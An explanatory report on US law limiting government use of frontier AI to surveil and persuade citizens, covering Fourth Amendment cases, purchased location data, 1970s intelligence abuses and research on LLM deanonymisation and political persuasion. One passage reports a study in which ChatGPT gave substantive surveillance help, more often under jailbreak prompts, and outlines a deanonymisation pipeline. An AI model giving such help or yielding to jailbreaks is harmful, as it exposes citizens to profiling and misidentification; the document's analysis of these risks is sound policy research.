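# Legal limits on domestic government use of frontier AI for surveillance and influence

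## Which kinds of law limit a government's use of AI on its own citizens?

In the United States, limits on a federal agency's use of AI to monitor or influence citizens come from the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, statutes on wiretapping and record-keeping, clauses in spending bills, presidential orders to the intelligence agencies, those agencies' own manuals and, more recently, the contracts under which companies sell AI to the government. No single statute sets out what an agency may do with AI, and most of these rules are older than the technology.

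The subject drew wide attention in early 2026, when the Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out over a contract term against mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Anthropic's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time) for any lawful purpose. That standard excludes only what the law forbids, and few laws limit what the government can do with AI, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, published that March.

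Two hypothetical cases show why it is hard to say what the law forbids. In the first, an agency buys phone locations and other personal data from a broker, adds public social media posts, and asks a model who is likely to join a coming protest. The purchased data is on sale to anyone, and officials call it commercially available information. The agency taps no phones, opens no letters and orders no company to hand anything over. It gets a list of names, each with a guess about whether that person will join. But the First Amendment protects the political activity being predicted, and the people listed may have done nothing except fit a pattern the model associates with protesters. It is unclear whether the list counts as a search, a record, an investigation or just reading, and different rules apply to each. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives "Who is likely to take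 part in an ICE protest?" as a question that an intelligence analyst could now put to a model (ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency).

In the second test case, an agency runs a model that talks to citizens one by one to win support for a policy before an election. Officials often defend their policies in public, and few people would want a law against that. A chatbot that explains a new tax credit is similar to a leaflet, except that it can answer questions. But in this case, the model gives each citizen a tailored argument that nobody else hears. The applicable laws depend on distinctions unrelated to AI. The law on covert propaganda applies if the model conceals that the government runs it, the law on electioneering applies if it brings up a candidate, and other rules apply if the agency is the Army or the CIA.

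### What counts as surveillance

Surveillance means watching people, or gathering and studying information about them, to learn what they do, whom they know or what they think. Influence means trying to change what people believe or how they choose. Surveillance includes two separate acts, collection and analysis. An agency collects when it obtains information, and it analyses when it works out something new from information it already has. In the first test case, the purchase is collection and the list of likely protesters is analysis.

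Experts on this law disagree about whether analysis should count as surveillance. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the legal site Lawfare, advised Anthropic to limit its ban to the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans and not restrict what the government does with data it lawfully holds. He argues that a ban on analysis would cover too much, such as studies of how a disease spreads or a map of where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing. Just Security's article argues instead that what should matter is the outcome, the collection and analysis of vast quantities of Americans' information, however the government obtained it.

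Under Wittes's definition, a secret bulk purchase of the data in the first test case could count as surveillance, but the model's analysis of that data would not. That seems an odd place to draw the line, since a database of phone locations does little harm to a protester until someone or something identifies the protester in it. But his worry about overbreadth is valid, because a rule against all analysis of large datasets about people would shut down much of what a modern government does, including the census.

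"Mass surveillance" has no technical meaning in American law, so the label does not determine whether a practice is legal. Some of what it describes is plainly legal. Wittes's examples are cameras outside the Pentagon that match every visitor's face against images of known terrorists, and aircraft that film road traffic. Other kinds are plainly illegal, such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. This vagueness carries over into the contracts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* lists the meaning of "mass domestic surveillance" among the things OpenAI's agreement leaves unclear, and infers from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that the government must think some domestic mass surveillance is legal.

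Yet the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Just Security, maintains that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Both positions can hold only if the government defines "mass surveillance" narrowly, and accounts of its definition differ. Just Security reads officials as excluding purchased data altogether. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says officials use the term only for searching their databases en masse and have milder names for collecting the data. The two accounts lead to different answers in the first test case, where the model searches a whole dataset for anyone who fits. Under the essay's account, this is the mass surveillance the government says it doesn't do, but under Just Security's it may not count, because the data is bought.

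The Cornell law professor Michael Dorf, in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, argues that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, regardless of any contract's terms. He still thinks Anthropic had sound reasons to want a ban in its contract, which suggests he would not rely entirely on the courts to agree with him.

### Six layers of law

Where a limit is written down affects who can repeal it and who can complain when an agency breaks it. A ban in a statute therefore differs from the same ban in an agency's manual, even if the two are worded alike. In the table, an inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it with some legal independence from its head. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

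| Layer | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | How fast it can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment | Congress and the states, by amendment; the Supreme Court, by a new reading | Courts, when an injured person sues or a defendant challenges evidence | Years for an amendment; a single ruling for a new reading |
| Statute | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Courts, where the law lets people sue; prosecutors; inspectors general | Usually months or years, unless it has an expiry date |
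| Spending condition | The ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" | Congress, in each spending law | GAO, which can issue findings but cannot punish; Congress, through the next budget | At the next spending law, if Congress leaves it out |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The President alone | Officials who answer to the President; courts only rarely | A day |
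| Agency manual | The FBI's internal rules for investigations | The agency's head, sometimes with the attorney general | Supervisors, agency lawyers, the inspector general | Days or weeks, sometimes with no public notice |
| Contract | A term that forbids one use of a model | The agency and the company, by agreement | The agency and the company; citizens generally cannot | As soon as the two agree, or the agency changes supplier |

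The limits in the lower half of the table have already proved easy to change. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework of safeguards attached. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026. According to Just Security, the replacement requires AI use to be consistent with Americans' civil liberties but gives no details on how. The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions before it demanded their removal.

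An executive order is easy to revoke but can last for decades. Executive Order 12333 dates from 1981 and still governs much of what the intelligence agencies do. Its weakness is enforcement. In 2014 John Napier Tye, a former State Department official quoted by Techdirt, pointed out that the order is not a statute and had never had meaningful oversight from Congress or any court. The Fourth Amendment is hard to repeal, but agencies can read it narrowly. They take the position that the Supreme Court's warrant rule for phone location data applies when the government compels a company to produce the data, but not when it buys the data.

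Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that to the extent AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. Both could be right, because Amodei is talking about statutes and Horowitz about policy, which are different layers. But department policy belongs in the lower rows, where the department bound by a rule can also rewrite it. A lawful-use clause, which lets an agency use a model for anything the law permits, adds no protection beyond what the other five rows provide.

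### Where the present rules came from

Much of the law in the middle of the table responds to abuses exposed in the 1970s, and the Army's were among the first. The Pentagon had set up an Army Intelligence Command on 1 January 1965, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*. In 1970, Christopher Pyle revealed Army intelligence's domestic spying in the *Washington Monthly*. By his figures, cited in History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past*, more than 1,500 plainclothes agents working out of 300 offices were assigned to spy on the civil rights and anti-war movements. The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970) counted only 1,000 investigators and undercover agents, and described a computer-indexed microfilm archive of protest records in Alexandria, Virginia. In December 1970, Senator Sam Ervin read the Senate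 a letter from a former military intelligence agent about the surveillance of civilian politics, and hearings followed in February.

A Senate select committee under Frank Church then investigated the intelligence agencies as a whole. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) put the number of Americans in the Army's files at about 100,000. Army agents had gone to a Halloween party for primary school children in Washington because they suspected a local "dissident" might be there. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already published a study of the Army's reports, which overwhelmingly concerned peaceful and lawful activity and had no practical value to commanders dealing with riots.

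Other agencies worked on a larger scale. FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone. The CIA photographed the contents of nearly 250,000 letters over twenty years. Tom Charles Huston, who in 1970 had coordinated an attempt to get the agencies more authority for illegal domestic work, told the committee that such programmes spread from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign" and then to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

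The FBI also tried to change minds. Its COINTELPRO ("counterintelligence program") ran from 1956 to 1971 against five sets of targets, from the Communist Party to the "New Left", a label that nobody at the Bureau could define. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) counted 2,370 approved actions. Some were vicious, such as anonymous letters meant to break up marriages. One of the milder actions was an early form of the second test case. The Bureau mailed members of an anti-war group a newspaper article headed "Rabbi in Vietnam Says Withdrawal Not the Answer" to persuade them that American policy was correct. The committee called this sort of work covert action, meaning "clandestine activities intended to influence political choices and social values".

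The main reforms came between 1974 and 1981: the Privacy Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, attorney general's guidelines for the FBI, and Executive Order 12333. Their drafters were dealing with agencies that relied on human labour. In a sample of domestic intelligence cases, 83% involved informants and only 5% involved electronic surveillance. GAO's *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976) gives the Bureau's own rough staff estimates, based on two-week surveys, of 1,264 agents on domestic intelligence in November 1972 and 788 by March 1975, with fewer than 1,100 informants. The 65,000 files opened in 1972 amount to about one new file per week for each agent in that year's estimate, in addition to the cases already open. Half of the investigations of individuals that GAO studied failed to connect the person with any suspect group or its activities.

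Surveillance still required human labor after agencies began using computers. The CIA's Operation CHAOS, which ran from 1967 to 1973, used a computer to index about 300,000 people but built separate files on only about 7,200 Americans. The Church Committee did not explain the gap, but indexing a name takes almost no work, while a person has to read the material and write up each file.

This may be why the reformers worried so little about analysis. The Church Committee divided intelligence activity into collection, dissemination and covert action, with no category for analysis. Church had warned in 1975 that technology could leave Americans with "no place to hide". In a 2023 statement to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, Senator Rand Paul applied those words to AI tools that scan social media. But Church feared the ability to monitor messages, which is a form of collection. Because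 agencies had so few people to read the files, limiting what they collected also limited what they could learn in practice. Large language models weaken that link because they let an agency process more data with fewer people.

GAO treated the FBI's lack of analysts as a defect, writing that the Bureau had "no evaluation and analysis capability" in domestic intelligence and that its operations were therefore incomplete. A presidential commission on the CIA had already recommended that the Bureau or the Justice Department develop this capability. Attorney General Edward Levi was willing to improve analysis that prevents violence or counters foreign spies. However, he told the President in September 1975 that speculative research into the implications of political activities had no place in the government's main law enforcement agencies. Levi's position comes close to forbidding the first test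 case, at least for the FBI. But it was advice in a letter to the President, and a later attorney general could take the opposite view without asking Congress.

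## What do frontier models add to surveillance and persuasion?

A rough calculation shows how far a language model loosens the old limit on how much an agency's staff could read.

### The price of reading a million people's messages

Suppose an agency holds a year of messages from a million people who each write 500 words a day, or about 182 billion words in total. An analyst reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year can read 27 million words. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the messages contain about 243 billion tokens. The table assumes that an analyst costs $100,000 a year with overheads, and that reading a million tokens costs $5 with a frontier model and $1 with a small one. These costs are round numbers, not taken from a pay scale or price list.

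| Reader | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 6,760 people for a year | $676 million |
| Frontier model | 243 billion tokens | $1.2 million |
| Small model | 243 billion tokens | $240,000 |

A 500-token summary of each person, at $25 per million tokens written, would add $12,500. Even if the frontier model cost ten times as much, it would still cost less than 2% of what the analysts would.

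No agency would hire 6,760 people for this. The FBI had less than a fifth as many agents on domestic intelligence in 1972, and they read about the people they already suspected. So the model lets the agency read about everyone else, rather than saving it $675 million.

The calculation leaves out the cost of getting the messages, storing them and checking the results. Checking is the expensive part. If the model flags 1% of the million and an analyst spends an hour on each, the checking costs about $556,000, more than twice the cost of using the small model to read everything. An agency short of money would be tempted to cut the checking first.

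### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people post about politics under a pseudonym, which used to protect them because unmasking one account could take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with web search on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles from the profiles and gave the agent what remained. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

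To search larger numbers of accounts, the researchers built a pipeline. A model extracts personal details from each account's posts, a similarity search picks the 100 closest candidates, a second model chooses one, and a third checks the choice and gives it a confidence score. The researchers used it to look for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches were right, the pipeline identified 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, identified 0.1%.

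These subjects were easy targets because people who publicly link their accounts aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say this may have inflated their success rates. Wen and Li (2026) ran a harder test in *AgentDoxx*. They tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). They then wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with a public presence online, so that they knew the right answers. The five best of 15 model set-ups each named 47–48% of those people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so an agency could do this without any AI company's permission.

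Chatbot conversations can also identify the user. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether a provider could link anonymous prompts to users it already knows. With a threshold that accepted 10% of false matches, the method re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in a set of coding chats, but for only about 10% of users in a general set.

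### Inferring views that people never state

Besides names, the first test case requires a guess about each person's politics, often from posts that don't mention politics. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and others showing that models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. They also cite AutoProfiler, a system by Du and others that extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy.

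They cite no figure for political views, and there is little reason to assume that these can be inferred as accurately. A complaint about night shifts on the ward more or less reveals the person's job, but supporters of any party might complain about petrol prices.

Methods for attempting surveillance are easy to get. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 110 surveillance requests to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were plain and half used jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73%). It helped with about 71% of the requests about targeting individuals, which included using public posts to predict who would join a protest. When asked to profile people's politics in bulk, it explained how to train a classifier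 on word choice, emotional tone and moral language, but declined to supply a working script.

Hussain wrote and revised her prompts by trial and error, so these percentages don't describe surveillance requests in general. One person scored the answers, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version the free site serves. A skilled engineer could probably do the work without the model's help, as Hussain largely concedes. Still, the study shows that a model's refusals are an inconsistent safeguard.

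Instructions to protect privacy have a similar weakness. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, average success on a subset of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results, so an agency that keeps the search logs would have the name too.

### False matches

At 90% precision, one name in ten belongs to the wrong person, so a list of 10,000 would include 1,000 people who had nothing to do with the accounts. Wen and Li found that when the right name had turned up in the search results and the model still picked someone else, it named a specific, uninvolved person in 82% of cases.

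Models attach a confidence level to each answer, and it is often informative. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the meaning of the labels varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "Very High" answers were right 97% of the time and its "High" answers 44%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "Very High" answers were right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it. Without search, the model also used its two top labels far more often. An analyst who had learned to trust the label could not tell from it that accuracy had fallen.

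This problem gets worse when the targets are a small share of the population. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million will join a protest, and a model correctly classifies 90% of protesters and 90% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 protesters and 99,000 others, so eleven in twelve of the people it flags will not protest.

An agency can avoid many false positives by accepting a shorter list. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, their method could find about 9% of those matches with 90% precision. This works for matching accounts because researchers can set the threshold by testing the method on known pairs. But a forecast about a protest can't be checked until the day of the protest, and by then the agency may have acted on the list.

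The usual remedy is a human reviewer. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems used by states, including number-plate readers in the United States and live facial recognition in Britain. It finds that human oversight was ineffective where the people operating a system didn't follow its rules. The evidence comes from public documents and press reports, so it can't establish how often this happens. The harm to individuals is real. Hussain cites the case of a Black man in the United States whom police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to someone else.

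### Models as persuaders

Unlike a leaflet written for everybody, a model can answer each reader's objections, and the largest experiment on this suggests that doing so makes it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Agreement, on a 100-point scale, rose by up to about 12 points more than in a control group, depending on the model. Talking with a model moved people 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message written by a model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

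The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with what looked like facts. The techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving a model information about the person so that it could tailor its argument added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one in the United States. They found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the British result. Still, both studies suggest that tailoring the argument may matter least in the second test case, even though it sounds like the sinister part.

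Studies of persuasion about candidates bear more directly on electioneering than studies of persuasion about issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. A commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, reports a sample of more than 5,800. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. But the participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not appear in a real campaign.

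*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 text conversations in Britain. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned a bonus for each conversation that rose with how persuasive they were relative to the AI. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The advantage seems to be speed. A model wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the experiment held the models to roughly human length and pace, the debaters, who had been coached by then, tied with them. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, and how many of a persuader's claims were wrong had almost no bearing on whether they felt lied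 to.

AI can persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The prompts and models that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. An agency might therefore get more people to act by mobilizing its supporters than by converting its opponents, although signing a petition is much easier than voting.

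### Would it work outside the laboratory?

Sceptics reply that all these participants were paid to take part, and that hardly anyone chooses to argue about policy with a chatbot. Their best evidence is a field experiment that ended weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

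After eight weeks, opinions in that group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread). Among people who had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the shift was about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

The stealth version rarely had a chance to persuade, because the subject came up in only 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it did come up, a passing remark persuaded few people. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

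Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. They also kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and didn't train the model to persuade, so a more determined operator might do better. Their experiment also differs from the government's situation in the second test case. It mimics a company that hides its message inside a product people use for other things, while the agency in the test case starts a conversation about the policy. That is much closer to the single open conversation, which had the large effect. An agency could also argue openly for the policy while hiding that it was the government, a kind of concealment the experiment didn't test.

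It is uncertain how many people would stay and talk. If 5% of the citizens an agency contacted had the full conversation, and each moved as much as Velez's participants did, support across the whole group would rise by about one point. That equals the stealth result without eight weeks of effort, but real volunteers might be more engaged in politics and harder to move. The effect also fades. In a follow-up with the debater experiment's participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign run in the last two weeks before an election would lose much less of its effect before the vote.

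## Does the government need a warrant to analyse personal data it has bought?

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, so a court hearing a complaint about surveillance must first decide whether a search took place. If none did, the amendment doesn't require a warrant or any other justification. If officials searched for evidence of a crime, they generally needed a warrant. A judge can issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up such evidence.

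Courts have not directly decided whether an agency conducts a search when it buys people's phone location data from a broker, or when it later analyses the data with an AI model. The closest guidance comes from cases about phone taps, bank records and orders served on technology companies.

### How courts decide what a search is

For a long time the Supreme Court mostly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public phone booth. They never entered the booth, but the Court held that they had searched him. Judges now use a two-part test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion in the case. The person must have tried to keep something private, and society must accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

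Two decisions in the 1970s limited what people could claim under this test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his landline. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. Applied without exceptions, the doctrine would cover almost everything a data broker sells.

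The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered phone carriers to hand over records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of these records was a search. It reasoned that a log of someone's movements reveals far more than cheques or dialled numbers. It also reasoned that people don't really choose to share this log, because a phone creates it automatically and modern life is hard without a phone. But the Court called its ruling narrow, left *Miller* and *Smith* standing, and declined to say whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would also be a search.

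### Chatrie v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to that question in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage seemed to show him talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find every phone that its Location History service had placed within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google handed over an hour of anonymous data on 19 users. The officers picked nine of them, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie.

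The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data was not a search because the data revealed too little, and that Chatrie had volunteered it by switching on an optional feature. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* because it located a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes and could even show which floor of a building it was on. She refused to exempt any period, however short, reasoning that an officer who opens a front door a crack has searched the house even if he sees only a rug. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie had volunteered the data, since Google had prompted users repeatedly to switch the feature on and warned some that their devices would not work correctly without it.

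Justice Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would abandon the *Katz* test. He instead asked whether the data was one of Chatrie's "effects", meaning his personal property. He decided it was, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it and Google had promised to guard it.

In the main dissent, Justice Alito argued that *Miller* should have settled the matter. The police had sought data covering a short period, centred on a public place, from a service that most Google users do not use. He also thought the Court should not have taken the case, partly because Google has since moved Location History onto users' own devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. Justice Barrett agreed with him on the privacy question, and Justice Thomas agreed that the Court should not have taken the case.

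The ruling left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the last two steps failed, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The lower court must also reconsider whether prosecutors can use the evidence anyway, under an exception for police who relied on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly apply, so the ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself. But it also notes that many other apps, including Starbucks's, still collect locations, and that police will now normally need a valid warrant to get those records.

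### Does paying for the data make a difference?

The agencies' view that the warrant rule doesn't cover purchases rests on the facts of *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, where the government ordered a company to produce records. The law firm ZwillGen likewise describes the clear holding of *Chatrie* as a rule about compelled production. Kagan's wording also helps the agencies, because she wrote that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand the information", and buying data isn't demanding it.

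A better argument for the agencies is that officials may usually look at whatever the public can. The Court has allowed police without a warrant to fly over a fenced garden and to go through rubbish left at the kerb. If an advertiser can buy a record of a phone's movements, an agency that buys the same record is behaving like any other customer. The broker also collected the data for its own business, and the Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act for the government.

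Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that *Katz* protects what people reasonably expect to keep private, however the government obtains it. Kagan usually wrote of police "accessing" or "acquiring" data, words that fit a purchase as well as an order. She also rejected the idea that ordinary phone use leaves companies free to pass users' private information to the government. In Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, the privacy advocate Jake Laperruque compares the purchases to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key, which nobody would call constitutional. But the comparison works only if location data belongs to the phone's owner as a home belongs to its tenant, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

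Tokson (2024) reports in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that some government bodies have concluded that the Fourth Amendment regulates purchases of personal data, but most treat buying the data as a valid way around it. Tokson considers much of the data constitutionally protected.

The critics seem to have the better case on compulsion. Alito wrote in his dissent that courts did not treat orders to produce documents as searches until at least the late nineteenth century. If he is right, compulsion alone can't explain why the orders in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* counted as searches, and the main reason must have been the sensitivity of the records. A court could still hold that a search requires both compulsion and sensitive records.

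The critics' case is harder to make when users have consented to the sale of their data. ZwillGen notes that *Chatrie* does not settle when someone has "truly shared" information, or what consent a company needs before it can make money from location data. If an app told users plainly that it sells their location data and that the government buys it, the agencies would have a much stronger case than Google's vague prompts gave them. Gorsuch's reasoning might also favour the agencies, because a user who has agreed to let an app sell the data has given up some of the control that made Chatrie's data his property.

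According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose account Resch cites, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has also argued in a heavily redacted two-page memo that purchased data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it carries an advertising identifier instead of a name or phone number. This argument is weak because a phone's location at night and during working hours identifies its owner fairly well. Resch cites a 2013 study in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. Google's first two batches of data in *Chatrie* also carried no names, and the Court did not exempt them.

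Courts have not tested these arguments, partly because of the terms on which brokers sell the data. The terms for Locate X, a location-tracking tool sold to agencies, have barred customers from using its data as the basis for a warrant or citing it in court. A defendant whose case began with purchased data may therefore never find out about the purchase, and other people whose data the agency bought are even less likely to learn enough to sue.

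### Why the Stored Communications Act does not block the sale

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer the public a communications or data storage service from giving customer records to the government, unless an exception applies, such as a warrant, certain court orders or the customer's consent. A phone company therefore can't simply sell its call records to the FBI.

But the Stored Communications Act lets the same company give those records to anyone outside the government, including a data broker, as long as it leaves out the contents of messages. The broker usually provides no communications or storage service to the public, so the ban doesn't apply when it sells the records to an agency. The agency can therefore lawfully buy records from the broker that the company couldn't have sold to it directly. Other laws may limit what a phone company can sell. Many apps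 that collect locations, such as games and weather apps, may not offer the kind of service that the Act regulates.

Resch describes two main ways that brokers obtain phones' locations. Some brokers pay app developers to include a small piece of code that reports the phone's position. Others take part in the automated auctions that decide which advert a user sees. The auction request can include the phone's advertising identifier and GPS coordinates, and bidders can keep this information even if they lose. The data may then pass through several firms. For example, Gravy Analytics compiled location data, its subsidiary Venntel packaged it for government customers, and Babel Street offered a search tool, Locate X, that reportedly drew on Venntel's data. A user of Locate X can draw a shape on a map, list the phones that entered it, and see where each one went before and afterwards.

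The tool does much of what Google did for the police in *Chatrie*, but without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned many government purchases of personal data, but the Senate did not take it up.

### What defence and homeland security agencies have bought

Lawsuits, procurement records, lawmakers and press reports revealed the known purchases, so the list is incomplete. The table draws on Resch and Just Security.

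| Buyer | Purchase | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | Phone locations from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app | The prayer app had more than 98 million downloads worldwide |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone locations, including some in the United States | Not disclosed |
| Several military branches | Access to a database of internet traffic | More than 100 billion new records a day |
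| Iowa Air National Guard, 132d Wing | One-year Locate X subscription | Just over $35,000 |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Venntel contracts in 2019 and 2020; a Babel Street renewal in 2020 | More than $2 million; nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | 12-month Babel Street contract in 2019 | More than $600,000 |
| ICE | PenLink tools, including phone-location search, in autumn 2025 | $2.3 million |

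The 98 million downloads do not mean that Special Operations Command received data on 98 million people, and it bought Locate X for missions overseas. Venntel advertised more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day, or about 60 points per device. That is fewer than the 101 a day in *Carpenter*, although GPS points are much more precise than cell-tower records. The prices are very low. The Air National Guard unit paid about a third of the annual cost of one analyst, assumed earlier to be $100,000.

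The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken department privacy policies and the E-Government Act of 2002 by buying and using phone-location data without the required privacy assessments (DHS OIG, 2023). According to Resch's account of the report, CBP's logs for fiscal years 2019 and 2020 contained more than 55,000 queries, and ICE's logs for 2020 contained more than 16,000. Staff shared accounts, which makes it harder to tell who searched for whom. One CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers, and the inspector general thought CBP would probably not have discovered this under its existing oversight.

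The inspector general urged CBP and ICE to stop using the data until they had completed privacy assessments. CBP told FedScoop that it had no need for the data after its contracts ran out in fiscal year 2023, according to *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*. ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped too, but the PenLink contract gave it the same capability again less than two years later. The inspector general had also recommended a single policy for the whole department, which was still an open recommendation on 9 September 2026, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open*. An agency could fix all of these problems, which concern privacy assessments and internal controls, and still buy location data without a warrant.

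### The intelligence agencies' own framework

The intelligence agencies have a common rule for purchased data, the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates these agencies, first published it in May 2024 and has since reissued it. It binds the intelligence agencies and the intelligence branches of larger departments, but not ICE or CBP, the agencies with the best-documented purchases.

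The framework applies extra safeguards to "sensitive" purchased data. A dataset is sensitive if the agency knows or reasonably expects that it contains a "substantial volume" of personally identifiable information about US persons (citizens, lawful permanent residents and US companies or associations). It is also sensitive if it contains more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of particularly revealing data. Such data covers political opinions, religious beliefs and health, and activities that establish a "pattern of life", help predict future acts or show people exercising their right to assemble.

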